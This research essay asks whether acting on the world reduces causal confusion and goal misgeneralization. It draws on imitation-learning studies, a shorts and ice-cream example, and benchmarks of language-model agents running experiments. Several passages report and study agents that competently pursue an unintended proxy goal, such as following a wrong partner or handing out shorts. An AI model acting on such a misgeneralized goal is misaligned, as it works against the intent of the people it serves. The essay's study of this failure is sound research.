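# Does learning from one's own interventions reduce causal confusion and goal misgeneralization?

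## Passive data, self-generated data and two kinds of failure

Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization can both make a machine-learning system do well in training and badly afterwards. A causally confused system relies on something that merely correlates with the right action or outcome, as if it were the cause. A system whose goal has misgeneralized stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that happened to earn high reward in training. Both failures arise from correlations in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. Acting on the world might reduce them, because it lets a system break a correlation and learn from the result, which a system that only studies recordings cannot do.

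The answer may well differ for causal confusion and goal misgeneralization. An agent that acts gets evidence about what causes what, but it learns what its designers want only as far as the reward reflects it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that plans using a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which scores the predictions. A better transition model should make the agent less clumsy in unfamiliar places. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

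### Where the data come from

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. One way to learn a policy is behavioural cloning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a function is fitted to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. The learner never acts during training, so its data are passive, meaning that it had no influence on their collection.

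In online reinforcement learning, the data are self-generated because the current policy collects them. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The adjusted policy collects the next batch of data.

The difference matters once a cloned policy goes into use, because the clone's own choices, rather than the expert's, then determine which situations come up. A small steering error can take a cloned driver to the edge of the road, where the expert never went, and the clone must choose its next action from a view that isn't in the recordings. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs met in use differ from those seen in training but the correct response to each input stays the same. De Haan and his co-authors argue that much of the damage comes from correlates of the expert's actions, such as a dashboard light that comes on whenever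 the driver brakes. The light coincided with the right action while the expert was driving, but it may not when the clone is.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose the sun shines on 80% of days. A certain person wears shorts with probability 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.3 when it is not. The same person buys ice cream with probability 0.8 on sunny days and 0.1 on other days, whatever they have on. Over a thousand days the expected record looks like this:

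| Weather and clothing | Days | Days with ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, shorts | 720 | 576 |
| Sun, no shorts | 80 | 64 |
| No sun, shorts | 60 | 6 |
| No sun, no shorts | 140 | 14 |

Someone who sees only the clothes and the purchases will find ice cream bought on 582 of the 780 days with shorts (about 0.75) and on 78 of the 220 days without (about 0.35). Shorts predict ice cream purchases well but don't cause them. If a coin flip decides the clothing each morning, shorts are equally likely on sunny and cloudy days, and the purchase rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 with or without shorts.

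The weather here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate though neither affects the other. The two sets of rates answer different questions, and the notation keeps them apart. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when something from outside sets X to x, so that the usual causes of X no longer determine it. Setting a variable in this way is an intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the contrast in terms of populations: conditioning picks out a subgroup, while intervening asks what would happen to everyone. With W for the weather, the formulas differ in a single term:

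P(y | x) = Σ_w P(w | x) P(y | x, w)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) P(y | x, w)

The first formula weights each kind of weather by how often it occurs on days when people chose shorts, which are mostly sunny, while the second uses its natural frequency. A passive learner could use the second formula to work out the 0.66 without any coin flips, but only if its data included a weather column.

Observed rates can exaggerate an effect, and they can even rank two options in the wrong order. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else. Suppose the first treatment would cure the youngest 40% of all patients and the second only the youngest 30%. The records then show a recovery rate of zero for the first treatment, because everyone who receives it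 is too old to benefit, and 37.5% for the second. If all patients received the same treatment, the recovery rate would be 40% with the first and 30% with the second.

### When an agent's action is an intervention

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, come close to saying that an agent's own actions are interventions by definition. They argue that an agent is aware of the causes of its own actions, so no unobserved confounder can link those actions to the rewards that follow, and plain conditional probabilities estimated from its experience are causal. They compare an athlete who learns from playing with a coach who learns from watching. An injury makes the athlete less likely to shoot and also makes a shot less likely to score. The coach cannot see the injury, so it confounds shooting with scoring in the coach's records. The athlete knows about the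 injury and can take it into account.

Bareinboim and his co-authors give a counterexample set in an imaginary casino, where gamblers choose between two slot machines. Without noticing it, the gamblers are influenced by whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The machines detect both conditions and pay out less often on the machine the gambler is inclined to pick. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine, while gamblers whom inspectors assign to machines by coin flip win 30% of the time. A gambler who noticed the inclination and did the opposite would win 45% of the time. So gamblers who accurately recorded only their own choices and results could still estimate each machine's win rate at half of what random assignment would show.

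The disagreement depends on whether the agent has access to the causes of its own action. It is doubtful that people do, but fairly safe to assume that a program does if it logs every input to its policy and draws its random choices from a random-number generator. The assumption is less safe if the part of the program that learns about consequences receives less information than the part that chose the action. Under the exact condition given in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026), an action that sets X counts as do(X = x) if the agent's control signal fixes the value independently of the usual causes of X and of the noise that otherwise affects it. By this standard, a language model can intervene by running code or writing to a database, but not by rephrasing a prompt to itself and observing the reply, because the process under study also produced the rephrased prompt.

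By the same reasoning, some passive data is safe to learn from. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that observing an action and intervening to take it give the same prediction whenever the learner conditions on the action and the full state, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. Logged interactions are then enough to learn the effects of actions, provided they cover the relevant situations. Schulte and Poupart give the example of Go, where a program can learn from masters' games without a hidden-information problem because the whole position is on the board. Passive data is risky because it often doesn't record someone else's reasons for acting.

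### Two failures that can look the same

De Haan and his co-authors call causal confusion "causal misidentification" and define it as the failure of a cloned policy that mistakes the causes of the expert's actions. In its wider sense, causal confusion also includes mistakes about the causes of outcomes. For example, a program that has studied only clothing and purchase records might hand out free shorts to sell more ice cream, but this would not increase sales.

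In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, steering capably around obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, although it could observe its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of competence rather than goal misgeneralization, and it did less harm than following the wrong partner.

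*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization formally. The definition compares two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces in a new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that pursue various possible rewards, and the second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over policies that need not pursue anything. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that its behaviour looks like the pursuit of something other than the intended goal. Shah and his co-authors drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that it could perform the task after a little tuning. Their definition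 does not require an inner representation of a goal or a desire to reach it.

One could say that the sphere-visiting agent is also causally confused, because it took its partner's path for the cause of reward. Langosco et al. say only that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function, respectively. Real agents seldom show a clean split between these two kinds of understanding, but an invented example can.

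Two programs each run an ice cream cart and earn reward for every cone sold. In training, their only choice is where to park. Parking among people in shorts works well because sunny weather makes people both wear shorts and want ice cream. Then the owner stocks each cart with free shorts, and both programs start handing them out. The first has the intended goal but falsely believes that handing out shorts will raise sales. The second has no false beliefs and correctly predicts that sales won't change, but it hands out the shorts anyway because the goal it acquired in training is a crowd in shorts. This is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that recommends nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in the training situations. The free shorts create a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals recommend different behaviour.

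A week of coin-flip trials would correct the first program's mistake but wouldn't help the second, which could already predict the results. Further training with the crate on board might still change what the second program does, since the reward would favour leaving the crate shut, but it would do this by changing the program's goal rather than its beliefs about shorts. Nobody can yet reliably predict which goal a given course of training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each, treats that prediction as an open problem.

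### Four kinds of own intervention

"Learning from one's own interventions" can mean at least four activities, and they yield different information.

The most common way for a learner to generate its own data is to act for reward. The cart program, for example, parks where it expects to sell cones and repeats what raises sales. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) observe that a classic reinforcement learner may find out about its environment, but only to collect more reward later. It therefore tends not to try options that look poor. Chang and Geng also stress that a shortcut based on correlation earns the same reward as sound causal reasoning when it gives the right answer, so training strengthens the shortcut.

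Random exploration corresponds to the coin flip. It recovers the 0.66 because it breaks the link between the action and whatever would normally have prompted it. But it is inefficient, because it tries uninformative options as often as informative ones.

In a deliberate experiment, the agent picks the intervention whose result would best distinguish between the explanations it is considering. Yiu and her co-authors see this motive in children and in science, and they describe attempts to build it into machines by rewarding novelty or information. A known failure is the "noisy TV" problem, in which such a system keeps watching random static because the static is always surprising. They favour rewarding empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes, which static does not provide. They also note that the standard formalism treats an intervention as coming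 from outside the system, yet an experimenter's current beliefs decide which experiment to run. This seems harmless as long as those beliefs rest on recorded past results and not on a hidden factor that also affects the present outcome.

The fourth kind is a question to an expert or overseer. De Haan and his co-authors treat this as an intervention on what the expert sees, in which the learner brings about a situation and asks what the expert would do in it. The answer is evidence about the expert's reasons. Asking is the most direct way to learn about the intended goal, because the other three activities give evidence about it only through the reward. The second cart program needs no more data on shorts, but it could ask the owner whether a crowd in shorts is worth anything without the sales.

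Reading about other people's experiments fits none of these cases. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether an agent could learn to be a scientist from a textbook alone. A textbook contains interventions, and if it included a coin-flip trial, its readers would see the 0.66 as plainly as the people who ran the trial did. The data are still passive, because the reader could not influence which trial came next.

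Tests that the designer chooses are a separate case. Langosco and his co-authors trained some agents on versions of CoinRun, a simple platform game, in which they had moved the coin that the agent was supposed to collect. Those agents acted and learned from the results, so their data were self-generated, but the informative change was to the coin's position, which only the researchers could alter. If such agents end up with better goals, the varied levels are at least partly responsible.

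## What passive training leaves undetermined, and how far it gets

Without the weather column, the shorts record fits two accounts. In one, sunshine makes the person wear shorts and buy ice cream, and the shorts have no effect on the purchase. In the other, wearing shorts raises the chance of a purchase from 0.35 to 0.75, and the weather has no effect. A thousand more days of the same record wouldn't favour either account. They differ only in what would happen if a coin flip picked the clothes. The gap between 0.35 and 0.75 would disappear if sunshine were the cause and remain if shorts were.

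A learner that could pick the clothes would settle the question within a couple of months, but a passive learner can't. It isn't obvious how much this matters when the data are a large part of the text on the internet rather than two columns.

### The argument against scaling on fixed data

Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argued that it could matter a great deal. The scaling hypothesis is that AI systems will become generally capable if developers train ever larger networks on ever more data by the same simple method, empirical risk minimization. This method adjusts a model until its average error on a fixed dataset is as small as possible. For a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Kirk and Krueger, whose post is the source of the shorts and ice cream example, claimed that this method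 produces causally confused models when the data leave out a common cause, and that more varied data won't fix this.

To see why, suppose the person in the example moves to a place where only 30% of days are sunny but keeps the same habits. Over a thousand days there, they wear shorts on 270 sunny days and 210 others. They buy ice cream on 216 of those sunny days and 21 of the others, which is 237 of the 480 days they wear shorts.

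| Purchase rate | Sun on 80% of days | Sun on 30% of days |
|---|---|---|
| On days with shorts | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| On days without shorts | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| When a coin flip picks the clothes | 0.66 | 0.31 |

A model that sees only clothes and purchases can give only one estimate for days with shorts, and no single estimate suits both places. With a thousand days from each, its estimate would be 0.65, which is too low for the sunny place and too high for the cloudy one. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change that. The model could do better if its training data happened to match the climate where people will use it, or if each record included the place or the weather.

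A place label would mend only the forecasts, though. In the cloudy place the model would correctly expect purchases on 49% of days with shorts and 14% of days without, and an ice cream seller who took this as advice would still give away shorts for nothing. (The post's own formula weights sun and cloud by their overall frequency, which gives the rate under intervention rather than the observed rate. The argument survives the slip, because both rates change with the climate.)

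Kirk and Krueger worried less about forecasts than about developers using a model trained to predict as an agent. Like a driving model trained by imitation that drifts to the edge of the road, the agent brings about situations that its training data never covered, where the correlations it learned tend to fail. It may then simply perform badly. But if it learned to aim at something that only correlates with the intended goal, it may competently pursue that proxy instead. Kirk and Krueger saw this as a safety problem as well as an engineering one because they thought causal confusion was likely to keep models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to keep them from becoming highly competent.

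The later post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* puts the same point in notation. Training on a static dataset teaches a model P(X | Y), while dealing with users and the world requires P(X | do(A)), where A is the model's own action.

### Replies under the post

Several readers objected that internet text, unlike a two-column record, includes physics textbooks, reports of medical trials and plenty of everyday talk about what causes what. They argued that a model has to learn a good deal of this causal knowledge to predict the text well. One added that people also learn most of their science from books rather than controlled trials. Another answered that infants experiment constantly, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The reply was that this teaches basic physics but not noisy relationships among three or more variables, which adults often get wrong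 until someone teaches them the statistics.

The authors granted that models would learn to imitate how humans talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubted that the reasoning would be robust, because a model can do well on one set of problems without being reliable on others of the same kind. They were more hopeful about models that could use external tools.

A different objection, made in the comment *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* (OOD means "out of distribution"), was that a deep network can infer variables missing from its data. It can infer a hidden common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream without ever seeing a weather report, much as Mendel inferred factors of inheritance long before anyone could observe a gene. The reply in defence of the original position was that a model trained on static data can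 guess at such a variable but has no way to check the guess, and that Mendel needed interventions to make his discovery.

"Never" is right if the record lists only shorts and purchases, but too strong if the data also include good stand-ins for the hidden cause, sunny weather. If the record also listed sunscreen, umbrellas and sunglasses, a model could tell sunny days from cloudy ones almost perfectly, and would find that purchases on sunny days were equally common with and without shorts.

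Another commenter argued that models should drop shallow correlations and keep the causal structure as they grow, because the best way to predict a vast dataset is to compress it into short descriptions that cover many cases. The shorts example gives this some support. The account on which shorts cause purchases needs three numbers for every place: how often the person wears shorts, and the purchase rate with and without them. The sunshine account needs four numbers that hold everywhere, plus each place's share of sunny days. For one place, the shorts account needs three numbers and the sunshine account five, so compression favours the wrong account. For two places both need six, and for three places the shorts account needs nine and the sunshine account seven. Compression therefore favours the causal account once the data are varied enough, but only if the learner can tell the places apart.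 Ordinary text often contains clues about which place it describes, so the argument is stronger for language models than for models trained on bare tables.

The last argument in defence was that fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on more specific data, could remove the confusion. A confused model might fail at first in a setting where it makes decisions, then learn from its failures. One commenter cited evidence that networks often already contain the sound features and need only their last layer retrained to use them. The authors' side replied that further training of the same predictive kind might just teach the model the correlations of its new surroundings, as if it had swapped 0.75 for 0.49. They thought training on the results of the model's own actions would be better, but left open whether it would be enough. They called the power of fine-tuning the most important and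 most uncertain point in dispute.

The comment about hidden variables also said that causal confusion has more to do with capability than with alignment. A reply defending the original claim partly agreed, saying that a truly general AI would almost by definition not be confused, and that the claim was about whether static training could produce such an AI. This concession matters for goals because a system could correct every mistake about causes and still pursue a proxy goal, as the second ice cream cart does.

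### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

The dispute about books received an experimental test in 2023, when Lampinen and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation and then let them act. Their formal argument is short. Imagine a system of n variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, without loops, in which an agent can set any variable. The training data show an expert at work on many such systems, each with different arrows. The expert always sets every variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the findings to reach a goal:

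do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best actions for the goal

An imitator can easily copy the testing phase, because the sequence of tests is the same whatever the causal structure. Once it has run the tests on a new system, it has the same information the expert would have. It must then use the results to choose a good action, a skill that a passive learner could in principle learn from examples. Experiments were needed to determine whether a real network would apply that skill to causal structures it had not seen before.

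The main experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links and link strengths in every episode. The agent first had five steps to experiment, and in each step it could set one variable to 4 or −4. It then received a cue indicating which variable to make as large as possible. The training set allowed 1,277 patterns of causal links. D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly, though the two could correlate through a common cause. At test time, D strongly influenced E, and the agent had to make E as large as possible. An agent that had only memorized which variables could influence E in training would have ignored D.

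The trained agent came close to the best possible reward, including when D itself was the right variable to push. Lampinen and his co-authors also compared its choices with the expert's and with four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever test had produced the largest E or pushing the variable that correlated most strongly with E. The agent's choices matched the expert's most closely.

In follow-up experiments, performance fell a long way, even on familiar patterns of arrows, when passive observation replaced the testing phase in both training and evaluation. The agent also generalized less well when trained on 428 patterns instead of 1,277, and poorly when trained on 195. An agent trained only on linear effects still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when effects were nonlinear.

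Setting every variable in turn is impractical when there are thousands of them. A second task therefore had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked those five. The expert tested only the marked ones. The training data left out some sets of five, but when the agent met these sets, it still tested each marked variable once and left the others alone. Rules based on correlation did very badly on this task, because with so few observations an irrelevant variable can easily correlate with the target by chance.

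In the odd-one-out tasks, an agent sees a simulated room as pixels. The objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and in each episode the agent is rewarded for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, without being told which. For three trials it has a magic wand that can change a feature of an object, so it can make one object the only square, pick it up, and see whether shape is the rewarded feature. In the final trial it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature. Imitators learned to do this and succeeded with new combinations of features. They also succeeded when all three features started in a harder arrangement, in which the agent must change one object and then pick up another, although at most two features had started that way in training. But they learned much less readily unless they also had to predict written explanations of each result,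 such as a statement that shape was the rewarded feature.

Explanations had a more striking effect in a version without experiments. In training, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape went on to choose the uniquely shaped object when a different object was unique in each feature, and explanations about colour or texture had the corresponding effect. This result concerns goals more than causes. Choosing by shape, colour or texture led to the same behaviour throughout training, and a written hint, rather than an intervention, determined which goal the agents learned. The hint has to name the right feature, because an explanation that named the wrong one would presumably have steered the agents just as firmly.

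Finally, the researchers tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. They described the odd-one-out task in words and put four worked episodes in the prompt. The worked episodes rewarded only two of the three features, and the test episode rewarded the third. Chinchilla ran the experiments and chose correctly well above chance, but only when the worked episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the expert in the prompt stopped testing as soon as it found the answer, performance dropped, and it collapsed if the held-out feature was texture, which was always last in the testing order.

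All the experimentation results depended on training data that recorded an expert's interventions and their outcomes, and on a learner that could intervene for itself at test time. Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, had argued that a system that only optimizes some property of observed data can learn only associations. Lampinen and his colleagues replied that this limit need not apply when the passive data include experiments, as textbooks do.

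Their findings are compatible with Kirk and Krueger's argument, because the agent could not have learned from its training data that D affects E, only how to find out. Lampinen and his co-authors still expected agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Their systems were also small, with few variables and few possible experiments.

### Experiments by current language-model agents

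Chinchilla has been superseded by models that no longer learn only passively. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically train reasoning models by reinforcement on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Recent tests therefore measure the combined results of passive and active training. None of the tests described here varied the training, so they can't show how much of the skill came from reading and how much from acting.

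Some studies still give the model only recordings. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) showed language models ten frames of play and asked which of nine simple video games had produced them. The best model, QwQ-32B, was right about 77.5% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on good descriptions of the candidate games. When a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had to write the descriptions from the games' names alone, its accuracy fell from about 80% to about 45%. The researchers also asked models to reconstruct the rules. Drafting a causal diagram first produced the better version in up to 81% of blind comparisons. This shows that the diagram helped, but the better version could still have been wrong.

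Botos and his co-authors instead had eight reasoning models play twelve games of the same general type, with colours in place of descriptive names. The models had to discover the rules by acting. They received some general hints about such games, and their weights did not change during play. They solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for human players and 28% for a reinforcement learner trained on the games from scratch. The better models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but they were worse at using what they had found. Some smaller models replayed their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

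A simpler puzzle makes it easier to see which experiments are informative. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a machine that lights up in response to certain objects. Two of four objects are active, and the player must work out which two, and whether the machine needs both or just one of them. Testing objects one at a time soon gives the answer if one is enough. If both are needed, no single object lights the machine, and a larger group that does light it still leaves several explanations possible. The table counts the trials in which the player identified both the right objects and the right rule.

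| Player | Both objects necessary | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Human adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and her co-authors stress that it fell short of the top human players, but they selected those players for their perfect scores. The models always chose their own tests, so the experiment can't show whether choosing helped them.

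The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, who gave 13 models a budget and a hidden causal system with meaningless variable names. The task is to find the direct causes of an outcome Y and the size of each effect. Agents can buy passive records cheaply or pay more for experiments. Suppose A affects B, and B affects Y. Changing A will then change Y, although A is not a direct cause, and an agent can discover this only by holding B still while it changes A. The quantity it needs is

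E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x + 1, all others = z)] − E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x, all others = z)]

which is the change in average Y when Xⱼ goes up by one and nothing else moves. Liu and his co-authors call an experiment of this kind controlled. A routine statistical procedure, with one controlled experiment per candidate, found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the standard budget.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, could usually draw the right conclusion from controlled experiments but didn't run them itself. Given results from controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. Given results from experiments that left the other variables free, it did so in 9 of 15, though it was allowed to collect more data. Even when the researchers showed it the full causal diagram and asked only for the sizes of the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in any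 of 15 attempts.

Across all models, Liu and his co-authors attribute 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. Their scoring raises this figure because it assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and an agent can't misread a test it never ran. The drop from 14 to 9 also suggests some trouble with interpretation, since the model too often accepted weak evidence uncritically. Still, the comparison between supplied and self-collected evidence also suggests that experimental design is the larger source of error.

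With more money, agents tested more but hardly any better. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of exactly right answers from 17% to 78%, but even then only 15% of episodes contained a controlled experiment. Four basic statistical tools did even better on the smallest budget by using the cheap passive records well. This works because the benchmark has no hidden variables, so an agent can adjust for every common cause. With the weather column missing, no statistical tool could have made this adjustment for the shorts record. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can experiment, but it doesn't test the case that worried Kirk and Krueger.

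Written instructions had an effect similar to that of the explanations in Chinchilla's prompt. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode once the prompt included a five-step procedure, and they then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. Three other models ran controlled experiments without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes every time, but the other two did so in only 60% and 53% of cases, so running controlled experiments doesn't guarantee the right answer.

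## How a few interventions repair a confused imitator

Suppose a program learns to drive by predicting whether the driver is braking in each frame of a recording. Each frame shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers seldom change what they are doing from one frame to the next, so assume the action repeats 95% of the time. The light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 95% of frames. Assume that a rule based on pedestrians and traffic lights is right in 92%, because the program sometimes misreads the road.

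Behavioural cloning selects the rule that best predicts the driver's actions, which here is the light rule. Over 1,000 frames, the light rule makes 50 mistakes and the vision rule makes 80. But the light rule's mistakes occur in exactly the frames where the driver started or stopped braking. Once the program is driving, the light shows the program's own last action. The car sets off with the light off, so the program doesn't brake and the light stays off. The program therefore never brakes, even when someone steps into the road.

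Using both clues wouldn't necessarily help. When the light is off, the odds that the driver brakes in this frame are 5 to 95. If the vision rule reports a pedestrian and the two rules err independently, those odds rise by a factor of 92/8 to about 0.6 to 1, so the driver is still more likely not to brake.

If someone covers the dashboard, the program's accuracy in predicting the recording falls to 92%, but it drives much better. De Haan and colleagues, who use the dashboard example without these figures, say that a clone getting worse with more information is a "give-away symptom" of causal confusion. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem is ordinary covariate shift instead, though they describe the same failure, in which a car that has begun to brake keeps braking.

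### The same trap in driving and flight

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to imitate the built-in driver of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One version received the current scene as input, and another also received the car's recent path. The game's driver intervened whenever the network's car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds.

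| Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Adding history helped the network predict the driver's actions but made it drive much worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these figures as strong evidence of causal confusion. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show what the network was relying on. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed overfitting to the expert's data, and adding a road map also shortened the distance, to 219, without improving prediction.

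In a more direct test, Lee (2026) trained a drone to fly through simulated forests by cloning about 5.5 million frames of expert flight (*Aero-VPA*). On unseen expert frames, the drone's velocity commands were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's, but it completed none of its 60 missions. To find out why, Lee swapped one input at a time for the same input from an unrelated frame. Swapping the camera image or destination typically changed the command by 0.01 metres per second, while swapping the drone's own previous command changed it by 0.85. The drone was repeating its previous command and almost ignoring the camera image and destination. When Lee withheld the previous command, the drone copied its measured velocity instead and again completed no missions.

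This problem remains unresolved. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), by Park and de Haan's 2019 co-author Levine, still lists the harm from giving the policy history among the counterintuitive features of cloning.

### Why the recordings can't settle it

De Haan and colleagues draw the imitator's problem as a causal graph. At time t the learner sees a state Xᵗ with n components. Arrows run from some components to the expert's action Aᵗ, as from the pedestrian to the braking, but not from others, such as the light. The previous state and action, together called Zᵗ, influence every component of Xᵗ, so Zᵗ confounds the light and the braking.

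When the clone is driving, its actions replace the expert's in Zᵗ. This changes the correlation between the light and the right action but does not affect the causal arrow from the pedestrian to the action. To work no matter who is driving, a policy must therefore match p(Aᵗ | do(Xᵗ)), the expert's response to an intervention on the state. De Haan et al. prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can match it only if it has the correct causal arrows.

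Some statistical methods look for causal arrows in passive data. A natural test here is whether a component still carries information about the action once Zᵗ is known. De Haan and his co-authors tried this test on MountainCar, a small control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They had added the previous action to the state as a decoy. The table gives this remaining information in bits.

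| Component of the state | Information about the expert's action | The same, once Zᵗ is known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (decoy) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

This test identifies none of the three as a cause and ranks the decoy slightly ahead. The test fails because the simulator is deterministic. The previous state and action determine the present state, so the present state adds almost no information. De Haan and his co-authors think this is common in realistic imitation problems, and conclude that the learner must intervene.

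### One network for every possible graph

Each component either causes the action or doesn't, so n components allow 2ⁿ graphs. A graph can be written as a mask G, a string of n ones and zeros. Training 2ⁿ separate networks would be hopeless, so de Haan and his co-authors train one. For each training example they draw a mask at random, set the hidden components to zero, and have the network predict the expert's action from the rest:

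π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication component by component. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden component from one whose value is zero.

After training, any choice of mask gives a complete policy. The car example has two components, the road and the light, so it has four policies, which use both, only the road, only the light, or neither. All four come from the same recordings. Prediction error is a bad way to choose among them because it favours policies that use the light.

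Trying every mask is feasible with two components but not with 30, which allow about a billion. De Haan and his co-authors therefore give each component one weight and assume that the probability of a mask has the form

p(G) ∝ exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ)

This is an energy-based model, in which each mask's score determines its probability. The score is the sum of a separate weighted term for each component, so whether one component is kept doesn't depend on the others, and a higher weight makes a component more likely to be kept. The algorithm finds the weights by fitting a linear regression to the masks it has tried and their results.

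Suppose the car earns 10 points when it sees only the road, 2 when it sees both the road and the light, and 1 in each of the other two cases. Seeing the road raises the average from 1 to 6, so the road's weight is +5. Seeing the light lowers the average from 5.5 to 1.5, so the light's weight is −4. The most probable mask therefore keeps the road and hides the light. Here two weights replace four separate scores, and with 30 components, 30 weights can replace about a billion. This shortcut may fail if a component helps only in combination with another, because each weight captures only its component's average effect.

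### Driving or asking

The simplest way to score a mask is to run the policy with it for a whole episode and record the total reward. The algorithm draws a mask from the current distribution, scores it this way, refits the weights and draws again, so promising masks come up more and more often. This works without identifying which moment of the episode earned the reward.

If an expert is available, the algorithm can ask questions instead. It first drives with a mixture of all the policies and collects the states it gets into. For each state it then calculates how much the policies disagree:

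D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and π_mix is the mixture. The algorithm queries the expert only about the states with the most disagreement. It then scores each mask by how well that mask's policy predicts the expert's answers, which requires no more driving or questions.

In the car example, a state with a pedestrian in the road and the light off is informative, because the policy that sees only the road would brake and the one that sees only the light wouldn't. If the driver says "brake", that is strong evidence against the policy that sees only the light. Asking about a state with a pedestrian in the road and the light on wouldn't help, because both policies would brake.

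### How well the search works

De Haan and his co-authors tested the method on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, they added the previous action to the learner's input, displaying it in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Ordinary clones with this extra input predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly but scored well below clones without it. In Pong, the clone with the extra input scored worse even though it had the lower prediction error.

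On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by driving closed most of the gap within tens of episodes and found the right mask in both. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by trial and error until its behaviour matches the expert's demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. It did about equally well with and without the decoy, so it is another imitator that acts and escapes the confusion, though much more slowly. On the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance.

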